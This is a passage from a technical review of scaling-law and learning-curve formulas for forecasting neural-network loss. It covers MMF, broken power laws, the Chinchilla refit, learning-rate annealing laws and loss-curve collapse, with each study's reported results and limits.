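M1 is a pure power law, and M2 is a power law with an asymptote. M3 looks similar to M2 but has a different tail. For large x, M3 is close to a g^b + a b g^(b−1)/x, so its excess loss shrinks as 1/x, whatever the value of b.

M4 is the formula that Lee and colleagues later used to simulate curves for their forecasting network. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derived it in two steps. They began with a weighted average of a start value a and an asymptote c, in which the weight moves toward c as training continues:

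loss = (γa + c)/(1 + γ), with γ = b x^(−d)

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by x^d gives MMF, (ab + c x^d)/(b + x^d), which is M4 with α = 1. The second step was to let α vary, so that the formula also gives exactly M2 when α = 0. This α is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla law.

A simple classification problem shows why a start value is useful. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues drew random points in 100 dimensions, labeled them by which side of a plane they fell on, and flipped 20% of the labels, so that no classifier could have an error below 0.2. The error of logistic regression stayed near random guessing at first, then fell quickly, and only later followed a power law. M2 fit the tail correctly only when the group left out all the points before the power-law stage, while M4 fit it correctly with or without them.

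The main test covered 92 tasks. For each, the group fitted the formulas to the first half of the curve and scored them on the second half, so the horizon was at most twice the cutoff. On the 72 image tasks the horizontal axis counted the examples seen during training, and M4 had the lowest error in more than 70% of them. For the other tasks the paper prints each error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.015 means about 1.5%. The averages are:

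| Tasks | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 5 models | 0.220 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Language-model loss, 5 models | 0.018 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 | 0.0012 |
| Accuracy on language tasks, 10 tests | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The gain on translation may be less certain than it looks, because two of the five models have identical printed errors for M2, M3 and M4, which could be a copying mistake.

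On language-model loss, the case closest to the nanoGPT runs, M4 and M2 did about equally well. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues expected this, since M4 turns into M2 when the observed points already lie in the power-law stage. M4's start value helps with curves that are still leaving their initial plateau. The study did not include an exponential or the last-value baseline.

### Power laws with breaks

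M4 can only fall. It assigns exactly one x to every loss, so its curve can never return to a loss it has already passed. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Ethan Caballero and three colleagues, proposed a formula that can also rise, or fall in several stages. It joins power laws smoothly end to end. Kadra and colleagues tried a version of it in their ensemble. With one break, it is

loss = c + p x^(−q) (1 + (x/k)^(1/f))^(−rf)

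Here c is the asymptote and p sets the height. The break is at x = k. Well before it, the last factor is close to 1 and the excess loss falls with exponent q. Well after it, that factor is close to (x/k)^(−r), so the exponent is q + r. If q + r is negative, the loss rises after the break. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp corner. Each further break adds another such factor, with three more constants.

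MMF is a special case with one break. Setting q = 0 makes the first segment flat:

loss = c + p (1 + (x/k)^(1/f))^(−rf)

When f = 1/r, the outer exponent is −1 and the inner exponent is r, so the expression becomes c + p/(1 + (x/k)^r). This is MMF with start value c + p, d = r and b = k^r. Like M4, the broken law lets the early fall and the tail vary separately. With a flat start, the early fall grows as x^(1/f) while the tail keeps the exponent r.

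Caballero and colleagues ran their formula on the tasks from the M1 to M4 comparison. It had the lowest extrapolation error on 15 of the 20 language tasks and on 50 of the 72 image tasks, where M4 had the lowest on 10. They found that a small number of breaks was usually enough. They used the same short horizons as the original comparison and counted wins, so their results don't show how much accuracy the breaks added.

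### Whether a break can be forecast

Critics object that a broken power law describes breaks only after they have happened. If the next break lies beyond the cutoff, the observed points may contain no sign of it, and the fit will extend the last segment as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The forecast could then be badly wrong even though a broken power law describes the whole curve perfectly.

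Caballero's answer is that it depends on the sharpness of the break. In the one-break formula, the share of the change in slope that has already taken place at x is

(x/k)^(1/f)/(1 + (x/k)^(1/f))

If the cutoff is a tenth of the way to the break (x = k/10), the slope has already made 24% of its change for f = 2, 9% for f = 1, 1% for f = 0.5, and one ten-billionth for f = 0.1. Precise enough measurements can therefore reveal a wide break in advance, but not a sharp one. Reaching that precision may take a very large number of repeated runs.

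Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) tested this on sparse parity, a task in which a small network sees 40 bits and must learn whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. The loss looks flat for the first few hundred steps, then drops. The group averaged each point over more than 100 runs and forecast the drop accurately. They then simulated noiseless curves, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs. Even then, the fit could predict the curve beyond a break only if some of the observed points were close enough to the break.

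Much of the objection still holds. Someone planning a single expensive run has one noisy curve, not the average of a hundred, and doesn't know whether a break is near. A good forecasting record on past curves shows that sharp breaks just beyond the cutoff were rare in those curves, but it can't rule one out in the next curve.

### Many breaks, or the right structure

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends the broken power law to several quantities at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. The basic piece is a power of each quantity multiplied together, with breaks whose position in one quantity can depend on the others. The full law adds and limits such pieces according to fixed rules. A shortage of parameters or of data adds its own term, as in the Chinchilla law. Overfitting and a learning rate that is too high add terms that push the loss back up. A further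 rule keeps the loss from exceeding a worst value, by combining a piece u with a limit m as

1/(1/u + 1/m)

This is close to u when u is small and close to m when u is large. If u is the simple power law p x^(−d), adding the asymptote c gives c + m/(1 + (m/p)x^d), which is again MMF.

The group compared the law with the Chinchilla formula, with a version of it by Muennighoff and others for repeated data, and with three simplified versions of their own law. The full law had the lowest extrapolation error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. These are some of its errors on language models, measured as in the previous table:

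| Data | Chinchilla or Muennighoff formula | Broken power law in several quantities | Full law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, loss | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Transformers at a constant learning rate, loss | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent networks at a constant learning rate, loss | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Repeated data, with model size, tokens processed and dataset size all varying | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

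The middle column helps most in explaining why the full law does well. It is for a simpler version with the same breaks but without the rules for combining pieces. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, this version can approximate any continuous positive function as closely as the full law can. When written in logarithms, it is a neural network with one hidden layer and one unit per break. Such a network can fit almost anything, but nothing in it determines how the curve continues beyond the data. The full law's better forecasts must therefore come from its structure rather than extra flexibility.

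The image results are weaker evidence against older formulas, because the only outside formula tested there was the Muennighoff formula, which was designed to predict language-model loss. It has no upper limit, although the error rates it had to predict start near 100% and can't go higher. Its prediction errors on the image tasks were between 0.2 and 1.05, compared with at most 0.04 for the full law.

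Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks in their law by holding out some of the larger observed runs and keeping the number that gives the best predictions for those runs. They then refit the law to all the observed runs, from 20 random starting points.

### A law that levels off at both ends

Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu took the opposite approach in *Practical Scaling Laws*, the work that recommends setting a forecast's interval from past errors. They kept a single short formula and built three missing features into it. The Chinchilla law gives an infinite loss for an untrained model, it can't represent overfitting, and it doesn't distinguish new examples from repeated ones. Their law is

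L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ

D now counts only distinct examples, while T counts every example processed, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. For a language model it is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it needs no fitting. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is small, no data are repeated, and the overfitting term is negligible, the law is close to Chinchilla's, with A = (L₀ − E)a and B = (L₀ − E)b.

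For a fixed model and dataset, only the term b/T^β changes. Writing h₀ for the other two terms, the law becomes

L = (L₀ b′ + L∞ T^β)/(b′ + T^β)

where b′ = b/(1 + h₀) and L∞ = E + (L₀ − E)h₀/(1 + h₀). This is exactly MMF in the amount of training. It starts at L₀, and its asymptote L∞ depends on the size of the model and the dataset. The law thus does for MMF what Chinchilla's does for the power law, by tying together the curves of many runs.

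L is the lowest validation loss reached in a run. In most of the experiments, each value of T came from a run, or a branch of a run, that lowered its learning rate before stopping, so the curve does not trace the loss during a single run. Only the experiments on handwritten digits used a constant learning rate, so every point along a run counted as a data point.

Bryant and Liu tested the law on nine collections of runs, four of their own and five published ones. In one test they held back roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute, and in another the runs with the most distinct data. The rivals included Farseer, a law with nine constants whose exponent for data changes with model size. These are the median errors on the runs with the most compute in the published collections, each named after its source:

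| Formula | Chinchilla | Muennighoff | Gadre | Porian | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| Muennighoff | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.024 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Farseer | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| MMF in D alone | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Broken power law in D alone, two breaks | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| New law | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.005 |

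Across both tests, the new law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases. The Muennighoff formula had a lower error on children's stories (0.079 against 0.183), and Chinchilla's formula had a slightly lower error on handwritten digits. The Gadre column is based on only four held-out runs, so small differences there mean little.

The poor results of MMF and the broken power law are weak evidence of how well either formula describes a single curve. Both received only the number of distinct examples as input, although the runs also differed in model size. They therefore give the same forecast for two runs with the same data and different models, however many breaks the power law has. The comparison did not include the formula from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, which takes several inputs. The paper labels its MMF formula M4, but the formula has no free α and is plain MMF.

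On Bryant and Liu's own collections, where many runs repeat their data, removing the law's overfitting term worsened its predictions the most. Removing the upper limit L₀ worsened them slightly, and replacing h/(1 + h) with 1 − e^(−h) made no significant difference. The two versions approach L₀ differently, but both are close to h when h is small, so they have the same power-law tail. The held-back runs therefore don't distinguish the start of the MMF curve from the alternative.

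The hardest test used seven large runs that the Farseer group had held back from its collection of 400. These runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. This is a longer extrapolation than the factor of two in the M1 to M4 test, but still a short one for a laboratory planning a run a hundred times larger than its experiments. The new law again had the lowest error, slightly below that of Farseer's own formula and well below that of Chinchilla's.

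A law can forecast accurately over such distances even if its constants are wrong. On the Porian runs, where the new law beat all the others, its best estimate of E was zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.17. The other terms compensated for this impossible asymptote within the range of the data, but they would not do so far beyond it.

### The Chinchilla law refitted

The constants can also go wrong when nobody changes the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the published law. Hoffmann and colleagues had not released their losses, so the replicators recovered the results of 245 runs from the positions of the points in a figure. They could not obtain the published constants from these data. With one more digit in the exponents, the two laws are:

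- published: 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285
- refitted: 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The fivefold change in B looks dramatic, but most of it only offsets the change in the exponent. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the two laws predict these losses:

| Training tokens | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.44 | 2.16 | 2.01 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
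| Refitted | 2.43 | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.01 | 1.98 |

The published and refitted laws predict almost the same loss up to 100 billion tokens. At 10 trillion they differ by 0.07, and the refitted law predicts only about two-thirds as much benefit from the last tenfold increase in data. They also differ on how to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grows as C^0.46 under the published law, so data should grow faster than the model, but as C^0.51 under the refitted law, so the two should grow about equally. The refitted result agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used in the original work.

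The published intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably made fewer than 500. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so 245 runs should give intervals about 50 times as wide as those published.

Even these wider intervals depend on the assumption that the formula is correct. When Bryant and Liu fitted their law to the same 245 runs, the 95% interval for E ran from 0.42 to 1.88. Their law has three more constants than Chinchilla's, and in these runs T always equals D, so the terms for short training and overfitting can replace each other.

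### Starting points, loss functions and early points

A computer fits five constants by improving an initial guess step by step, so it can stop at a set that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, tested how much the guess matters by fitting the Chinchilla formula to the recovered runs, the Porian runs and their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

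On the recovered Chinchilla runs, a search that began at the published constants ended almost exactly where it started, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a law that fitted better. This supports the replicators' conclusion that the published constants were not the best fit. On the Porian runs, four of the five ways of choosing starting points gave nearly the same law, so how much the starting points matter depends on the data as well as the method.

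Li and colleagues also compared fits that minimized the squared error, the absolute error and two versions of the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size, so that outliers have less influence. The resulting laws differed less than in most of the other comparisons, but the model sizes they predicted to be best for the same budget still varied widely. Some researchers avoid the search by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. Li and colleagues advise against this because it exaggerates errors at small values.

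The choice of runs had larger effects. Leaving out the biggest models considerably shifted the recommended ratio of data to parameters. Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of tuning it for each, also changed the law greatly. Readers often can't check such choices. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided code for the analysis. Most did not report a meaningful test of the fitted law.

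Early points are especially hard to fit with the Chinchilla formula, because it has no plateau at the start. For example, the MMF curve used earlier, with a = 10.8, b = 0.277, c = 2.114 and d = 0.644, passes through losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5 at x = 1, 4 and 16. A power law through those three points has an exponent of 0.50 and an asymptote of 2.00. If the forecaster drops the first two points and uses x = 16, 64 and 256 instead, the exponent is 0.62 and the asymptote is 2.11, close to the true values of 0.644 and 2.114. However, the later losses span only 0.32, compared with 1.5 for the early ones, so the same noise would disturb the second fit much more. Dropping early points without adding later ones also leaves fewer points to average out the noise.

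The experiments with real runs reflect this trade-off. Li and colleagues fitted laws to the final losses alone and to data that included losses from partway through each run, sometimes leaving out the first 10%, 20% or 50% of those intermediate losses. Including intermediate losses sometimes made the laws more stable, but not reliably. The comparison can't show which choice forecasts best, because they judged the laws mainly by how much they varied and how close they came to the published Chinchilla law. That law was itself a poor fit, so being close to it doesn't show that a law is accurate.

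Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, and measured how well each predicted the losses of larger models left out of the fit. Including losses from partway through training made the predictions substantially more accurate, as long as the fit excluded roughly the first 10 billion tokens of each run. Predictions were generally best when the observed models were close in size to the target. But two runs of the same model could differ so much that training several small models was sometimes a better use of the budget than training one large one.

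## Language-model loss when the learning rate changes during the run

Losses logged partway through a run are hard to use in a forecast because the learning rate is usually still high at that point. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Most runs raise it from zero to a peak during a short warm-up, then lower it on a schedule. Loss falls when the rate falls, so a training curve shows the effects of both the schedule and more training.

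### The same step in a short run and a long run

The cosine schedule, long the standard choice for language models, depends on the planned length of the run. After the warm-up, the learning rate at step t of a run with T steps is typically

η(t) = η_max [0.55 + 0.45 cos(πt/T)]

The learning rate starts at its peak, η_max, and falls to a tenth of it by the end of the run. At step 10,000, the rate is 10% of the peak in a 10,000-step run but still 91% of the peak in a 50,000-step run. Both models have seen the same amount of text by then, but only the shorter run has benefited from a low rate.

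That benefit comes from reduced noise. A high learning rate speeds up progress, but it also increases the effect of noise from the random batches, which keeps the loss further above its minimum, as in Novikov's bowl-shaped example.

In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) compared cosine runs of several lengths. At each step count, the best model came from the run whose schedule ended there. They warn against extrapolating a cosine curve past its end. The late improvement comes from the falling learning rate, and the final rate is generally too low for much further progress. Raising the rate again makes the loss spike, and the model recovers slowly.

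A "longer run" can therefore mean either the continuation of a finished run or a new run with a longer schedule, and a forecast for one does not apply to the other. Schedules also complicate comparisons between models. In the 90 nanoGPT runs, for example, a small model that had used the same compute as a large one was further through its schedule, so its learning rate was lower.

### The annealing law

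Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula that takes the schedule into account. Annealing is another word for lowering the learning rate. The loss at step s is

L(s) = L₀ + A S₁^(−α) − C S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen. A reduction of size Δη contributes Δη(1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ) to S₂ after n steps, where λ is a constant just below 1. With λ = 0.999, the value Tissue and colleagues used, a reduction reaches half of its full effect after about 700 steps.

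They added this delay after an experiment in which they lowered the learning rate and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They could not find the cause, but they tested one likely explanation, a memory setting in the optimizer, and showed that it made no difference.

At a constant learning rate, S₂ is zero and S₁ is proportional to the number of steps, so the law becomes an ordinary power law with asymptote L₀. For cosine runs that end at a rate of zero, S₁ is half the peak rate times the number of steps, and S₂ is nearly the same for every long run. Their final losses therefore follow a power law in the length of the run, with the same exponent but a lower asymptote. This is why the Chinchilla form can fit the final losses of many runs even though the loss within a single cosine run does not follow that curve.

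Tissue and colleagues fitted the law to one constant and one cosine run of a model with 594 million parameters. Each run had 20,000 steps and a peak rate of 0.0002. The result was

L = 2.628 + 0.429 S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 S₂

With these constants, the law predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under other schedules with an average error of about 0.2%. One of those schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate after lowering it, which neither of the fitted runs had done. The group also reports good predictions for a run ten times longer, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

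The formula predicts a final loss of 2.67 for a cosine run of 100,000 steps that ends at a rate of zero. A run planned for 500,000 steps would have a loss of 2.70 at step 100,000 but would finish at 2.60. In short runs, lowering the rate can lead to a higher loss than keeping it constant, because it also slows the growth of S₁. At 20,000 steps the formula gives 2.83 for a constant rate and 2.84 for a cosine schedule, and Tissue and colleagues observed the same order in their runs.

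They estimate that fitting their law needs less than 1% of the compute required to fit the Chinchilla law, because every logged loss counts as a data point. This overstates the saving, since 100 losses from one run share the same random start and data order, so they contain less information than the final losses of 100 separate runs.

### Fitting a formula in steps alone

The power law, exponential and MMF formulas contain no learning rate, so a fit has to explain the effect of the schedule with the constants it has. Suppose someone fits them to the 100,000-step cosine run above. According to the annealing law, its losses are 2.886, 2.799, 2.723, 2.681 and 2.667 at 12,500, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps. These are the curves through three of the points at a time, with MMF again starting at 10.8:

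| Points fitted (thousands of steps) | Formula | Tail exponent | Asymptote | Forecast at 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5, 25, 50 | Power law | 0.21 | 2.23 | 2.54 |
| 12.5, 25, 50 | Exponential | – | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| 12.5, 25, 50 | MMF | 0.24 | 2.27 | 2.54 |
| 50, 75, 100 | Power law | 2.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 50, 75, 100 | Exponential | – | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 50, 75, 100 | MMF | 2.02 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

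A new cosine run of 500,000 steps would end at a loss of 2.60, and the final losses of longer runs would approach 2.55 with an exponent of 0.55. None of the six fits comes close to these values, although the data contain no noise.

In the first half of the run, the falling learning rate partly makes up for the slowing progress. Power-law and MMF fits therefore have a slow tail and a very low asymptote. Near the end, the learning rate is almost zero and the weights hardly move, so the curve flattens abruptly. Fits of all three formulas then have a fast tail and an asymptote just below the last loss. Their close agreement doesn't show that the model has reached its limit, because the flattening comes from the end of the schedule.

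Forecasts to the planned end of the same run are affected much less. Despite its implausible asymptote, the power law through the first three points predicts a loss of 2.66 at step 100,000, where the actual loss is 2.67. This is consistent with Choshen and colleagues' finding that a model's final loss can generally be estimated about a third of the way through training.

### A constant rate with a short final decay

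A simple remedy is to keep the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lower it only at the end. Runs of any length then follow the same loss curve until the rate is lowered. A forecaster can also save the model at several points in one long run and train briefly from each while lowering the rate, which gives the final loss for several run lengths. With a cosine schedule, each of those losses would require a run from scratch.

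Hägele and colleagues found that a constant learning rate followed by a decay over the last 20% of steps matched a well-tuned cosine schedule in a model with 210 million parameters. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay over the last 5% nearly matched the cosine schedule. The two schedules also matched in a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion and 460 billion tokens. The researchers tried only one short run at 8 billion parameters, with the same result.

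They then trained models of 33 million to 360 million parameters, each for three training lengths. One run per size at a constant learning rate, with three short decays, gave nearly the same final losses as separate cosine runs and used half the compute. They estimate that the original Chinchilla experiments would have taken 2.36 × 10^23 operations this way instead of 5.59 × 10^23.

The forecaster still has to choose between fitting the losses from the constant part of the schedule and fitting the losses after decay. A fit to the constant part predicts the loss before the decay, which is higher than the loss of the finished model. Subtracting the drop measured in a short run can also be inaccurate, because Tissue and colleagues found that the drop grows with the model's size and with the number of decay steps. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which uses the same S₂ for models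 trained on text and images, also reports a larger drop in text loss for larger models, but no such effect for image captions. Fitting the losses after decay avoids having to estimate the drop, though if the decays branch off from one run, their losses share its noise.

Hägele and colleagues found that a learning-rate decay that starts steeply and then slows, following one minus a square root, worked better than a straight line. Tissue and colleagues' annealing law predicted that this shape would give a lower loss than a cosine-shaped decay when the decay took up 10% of the run, but a higher loss when it took up 50%. They then trained models for 50,000 steps and found that both predictions held.

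### The multi-power law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, start from the same idea but replace the annealing term:

L(t) = L₀ + A (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − Σ B(η_(k−1) − η_k) [1 − (1 + C η_k^(−γ) S_k(t))^(−β)]

The sum runs over all steps k from the end of the warm-up to the current step t. The parts have these meanings:

- L₀ is the asymptote for a run that stays at the peak rate. A run that lowers its rate can end below L₀.
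- A(S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) is a power law in the summed learning rate, where S_W is the sum during the warm-up and S₁(t) the sum since then.
- B(η_(k−1) − η_k) is the full benefit of the reduction at step k, which is proportional to its size.
- The square bracket is the share of that benefit that has arrived by step t. S_k(t) is the learning rate summed since the reduction. The share starts near 0 and approaches 1 as training continues. The factor η_k^(−γ) adjusts its speed to the new rate.

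Luo and colleagues found this form by studying a single large reduction in the learning rate. They trained a model at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, lowered the rate to 0.00009, and compared this run with one that stayed at 0.0003. To separate the benefit of the lower rate from the slower movement of the weights, they compared points where the two runs had the same summed learning rate. For example, 3,000 steps at the lower rate correspond to 900 at the higher one. The gap in loss grew quickly at first and then slowly, up to about 0.09. A power law described this growth better than an exponential, which levelled off too soon.

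With β = 0.4, the value used in these experiments, reaching 90% of the benefit takes about 68 times as much training, measured by summed learning rate, as reaching half of it. With an exponential, it would take 3.3 times as much.

The annealing law is the multi-power law with an exponential in place of the power law in the bracket and steps in place of the summed rate. Because it counts steps, its predicted loss keeps falling for a while if the rate reaches zero at the end of a run, even though the weights have stopped moving. Tissue and colleagues noticed this and tried a correction, but it hardly changed the fit. In the multi-power law, the predicted loss stops changing when the rate is zero.

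#### Schedules, model sizes and errors

For the main test, Luo and colleagues fitted the seven constants separately for models with 25 million, 100 million and 400 million parameters. Each fit used three runs: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps, and a 16,000-step run that lowered its rate once, to 30% of the peak. They then predicted

- constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps
- 24,000-step runs with a constant rate and a final decay, either linear or exponential
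- 16,000-step runs that lowered the rate once, to 10% or 60% of the peak

These are the average and worst relative errors, in percent:

| Parameters | Annealing law: average | worst | Multi-power law: average | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 400 million | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

The final losses of three runs that differed only in their random initial weights and data order had a standard deviation of about 0.001. The multi-power law's average absolute errors were 0.004 to 0.005, so a better formula could reduce them only slightly.

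Much of the formula's accuracy comes simply from including the schedule. On the smallest model, a power law in the summed rate, with no term for reductions, had an average error of 1.11%. Adding a term proportional to the fall in the rate cut this to 0.23%. The full formula had an error of 0.12%, and a version with an exponential in the bracket had 0.13%. The evidence that the loss responds slowly to each reduction therefore comes mainly from the runs with a single large drop in the rate, not from the forecasts of ordinary schedules.

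In other tests, the law predicted 72,000-step runs of a model with 1 billion parameters from constant and cosine runs of 24,000 steps. It also predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run of the 400-million-parameter model. On that run, its error was less than a third of the error from a power law fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs, which together used about five times as much compute. Accuracy declined somewhat at higher peak learning rates, and Luo and colleagues saw small deviations in long runs.

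A harder test is to have a computer search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, because the search favors schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. The annealing law fails this test because, as Luo and colleagues prove, its best schedule is degenerate and lowers the learning rate far too late. The multi-power law produced a constant rate followed by a smooth decay to almost zero, although none of the runs used to fit it had that shape. Real runs with this schedule ended with a loss more than 0.02 below that of cosine runs, and also beat tuned versions of the usual constant rate with final decay.

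Luo and colleagues explain the power law in the bracket as an average of exponentials, which can also give a training curve a power-law tail. In their explanation, the noise in each direction of a bowl-shaped loss surface settles exponentially after the learning rate falls. This requires the curvatures and the noise to follow suitable power-law distributions.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one

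The annealing and multi-power laws predict the loss curve of a run under a different schedule. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) kept the schedule fixed and varied the model size. They trained models of about 10 million to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games, each for the compute-optimal length for its size. They then divided each run's excess loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes coincided, which they call collapse.

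#### Why a sum of power laws collapses

At a constant learning rate, every point of a run is also the end of a shorter run, so a training curve can follow the Chinchilla form E + A/N^α + B/D^β. For a given compute budget, the best split between parameters N and tokens D is the one where moving 1% of the budget from one to the other changes nothing. This requires

α A/N^α = β B/D^β

At the end of a compute-optimal run, the data term is thus always α/β times the model term, whatever the size of the model. After a fraction x of the run, the data term is x^(−β) times its final value, while the model term is the same throughout. The excess loss divided by its final value is

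(β + α x^(−β))/(α + β)

N and D cancel out, so the curve is the same for every model size. With the published Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the excess loss is 1.50 times its final value after a tenth of the run and 1.12 times after half of it. N and D cancel only if E is correct and each model trains for the same multiple of its optimal length.

#### Why collapse survives other schedules

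When the learning rate falls during the run, the loss drops in ways that a sum of power laws cannot describe. Qiu and colleagues report that the formula fails under most schedules, and that each of these gives the loss curve a different shape. Yet when models of different sizes are trained with the same schedule, their loss curves still collapse onto a single curve when rescaled.

Their explanation is that noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to the variance of the gradients, the directions calculated from each batch. In their runs, the ratio of this variance to the excess loss depended on the fraction of training completed, but hardly on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies every model's excess loss by about the same factor at each stage, so the curves stay together.

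With a falling learning rate, the normalized curves of different models differed less than the unnormalized curves of one model trained from different random starts. This can happen because each curve is divided by its own final loss. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance halfway through usually ends slightly high as well, so the division removes most of that chance variation. A low learning rate late in training also limits new noise.

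#### Checking a run in progress

When loss curves collapse, small runs provide a reference curve for forecasting a large run's final loss. Suppose that, on the reference curve, excess loss at the halfway point is 1.12 times its final value. If the irreducible loss is 1.80 and a large run has reached 2.36 by halfway, its excess loss of 0.56 should shrink to 0.56/1.12 = 0.50, which gives a final loss of 2.30. If this forecast rises steadily as the run continues, something has probably gone wrong, even if the loss is still falling.

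In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check while training Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault showed up as a deviation from the reference well before the loss began to rise.

They found that language models' loss curves collapse only if three things match: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. That share depends on the batch size, the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. When all three matched approximately, models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters had very similar curves, across a thousandfold range of compute. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse, because the models differ in tokens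 per parameter and in the averaging period.

Loss curves collapse only if the models are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Training the same model on ten times more text changes this ratio and with it the shape of the curve, which then falls earlier and stays flat for longer. Collapse therefore helps predict a larger model's loss from smaller models trained at the same ratio, but not how much one model would gain from a longer run.

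The theory is also incomplete. Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting the irreducible loss, as their derivation requires, but Bergsma and colleagues got the best match by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything. A sum of power laws with a positive asymptote doesn't predict the second result.

A deviation can also come from a poor choice of settings. In one of their chess experiments, Qiu and colleagues increased the training length too quickly with model size. The final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated. The check can miss a fault that affects every size in the same way, because the curves would still collapse.

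### Forecasts published before the run finished

Most of the forecasts described so far were made after the runs had ended, by leaving the later points out of the fit. The forecaster could have tried several formulas or dropped inconvenient early points after seeing the later losses. Publishing the forecast before the run reaches the later points rules this out.

In 2026, Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, forecast the final loss of the largest model in Delphi, a series of models of increasing size. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, using 10^23 operations. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast, registered in advance and based on runs with 300 times less compute, was accurate to within 0.2%. At a loss of 2.5, that would be an error of 0.005. The forecast was not trivial, because 300 times more compute would remove more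 than half of the excess loss if the published Chinchilla exponents applied.

The Delphi recipe specifies how to choose the learning rate and other settings at each model size. The largest run warmed up its learning rate over the first 10% of steps and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. Because the forecast compares finished models trained by one recipe, it avoids most of the problems with using losses from partway through a run. It supports extrapolating from small models to large ones, but doesn't test whether a power law, an exponential or MMF can predict the rest of a single training curve.

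*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* compares four learning-curve formulas on a later stage of training, in which Delphi models continue on a mixture that includes mathematics. It fits each formula to the beginning of a run and scores its forecast of the final loss. The formulas include a power law, an exponential and a "rational" curve with the same shape as MMF. Each has the final loss as one of its constants in place of the asymptote, which makes the result easier to read but doesn't change the curves. A change in the learning rate after the fitted portion can therefore still make the forecasts wrong. A second set of fits covers many runs together and includes the learning rate as an input.

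Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time, and its predicted loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished run achieved a lower loss, which is better for the model, but the difference is still a forecast error. Someone using the same method to decide whether a run is worth its cost could wrongly reject it.

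## Reward curves in reinforcement learning: an S-shaped formula against a power law

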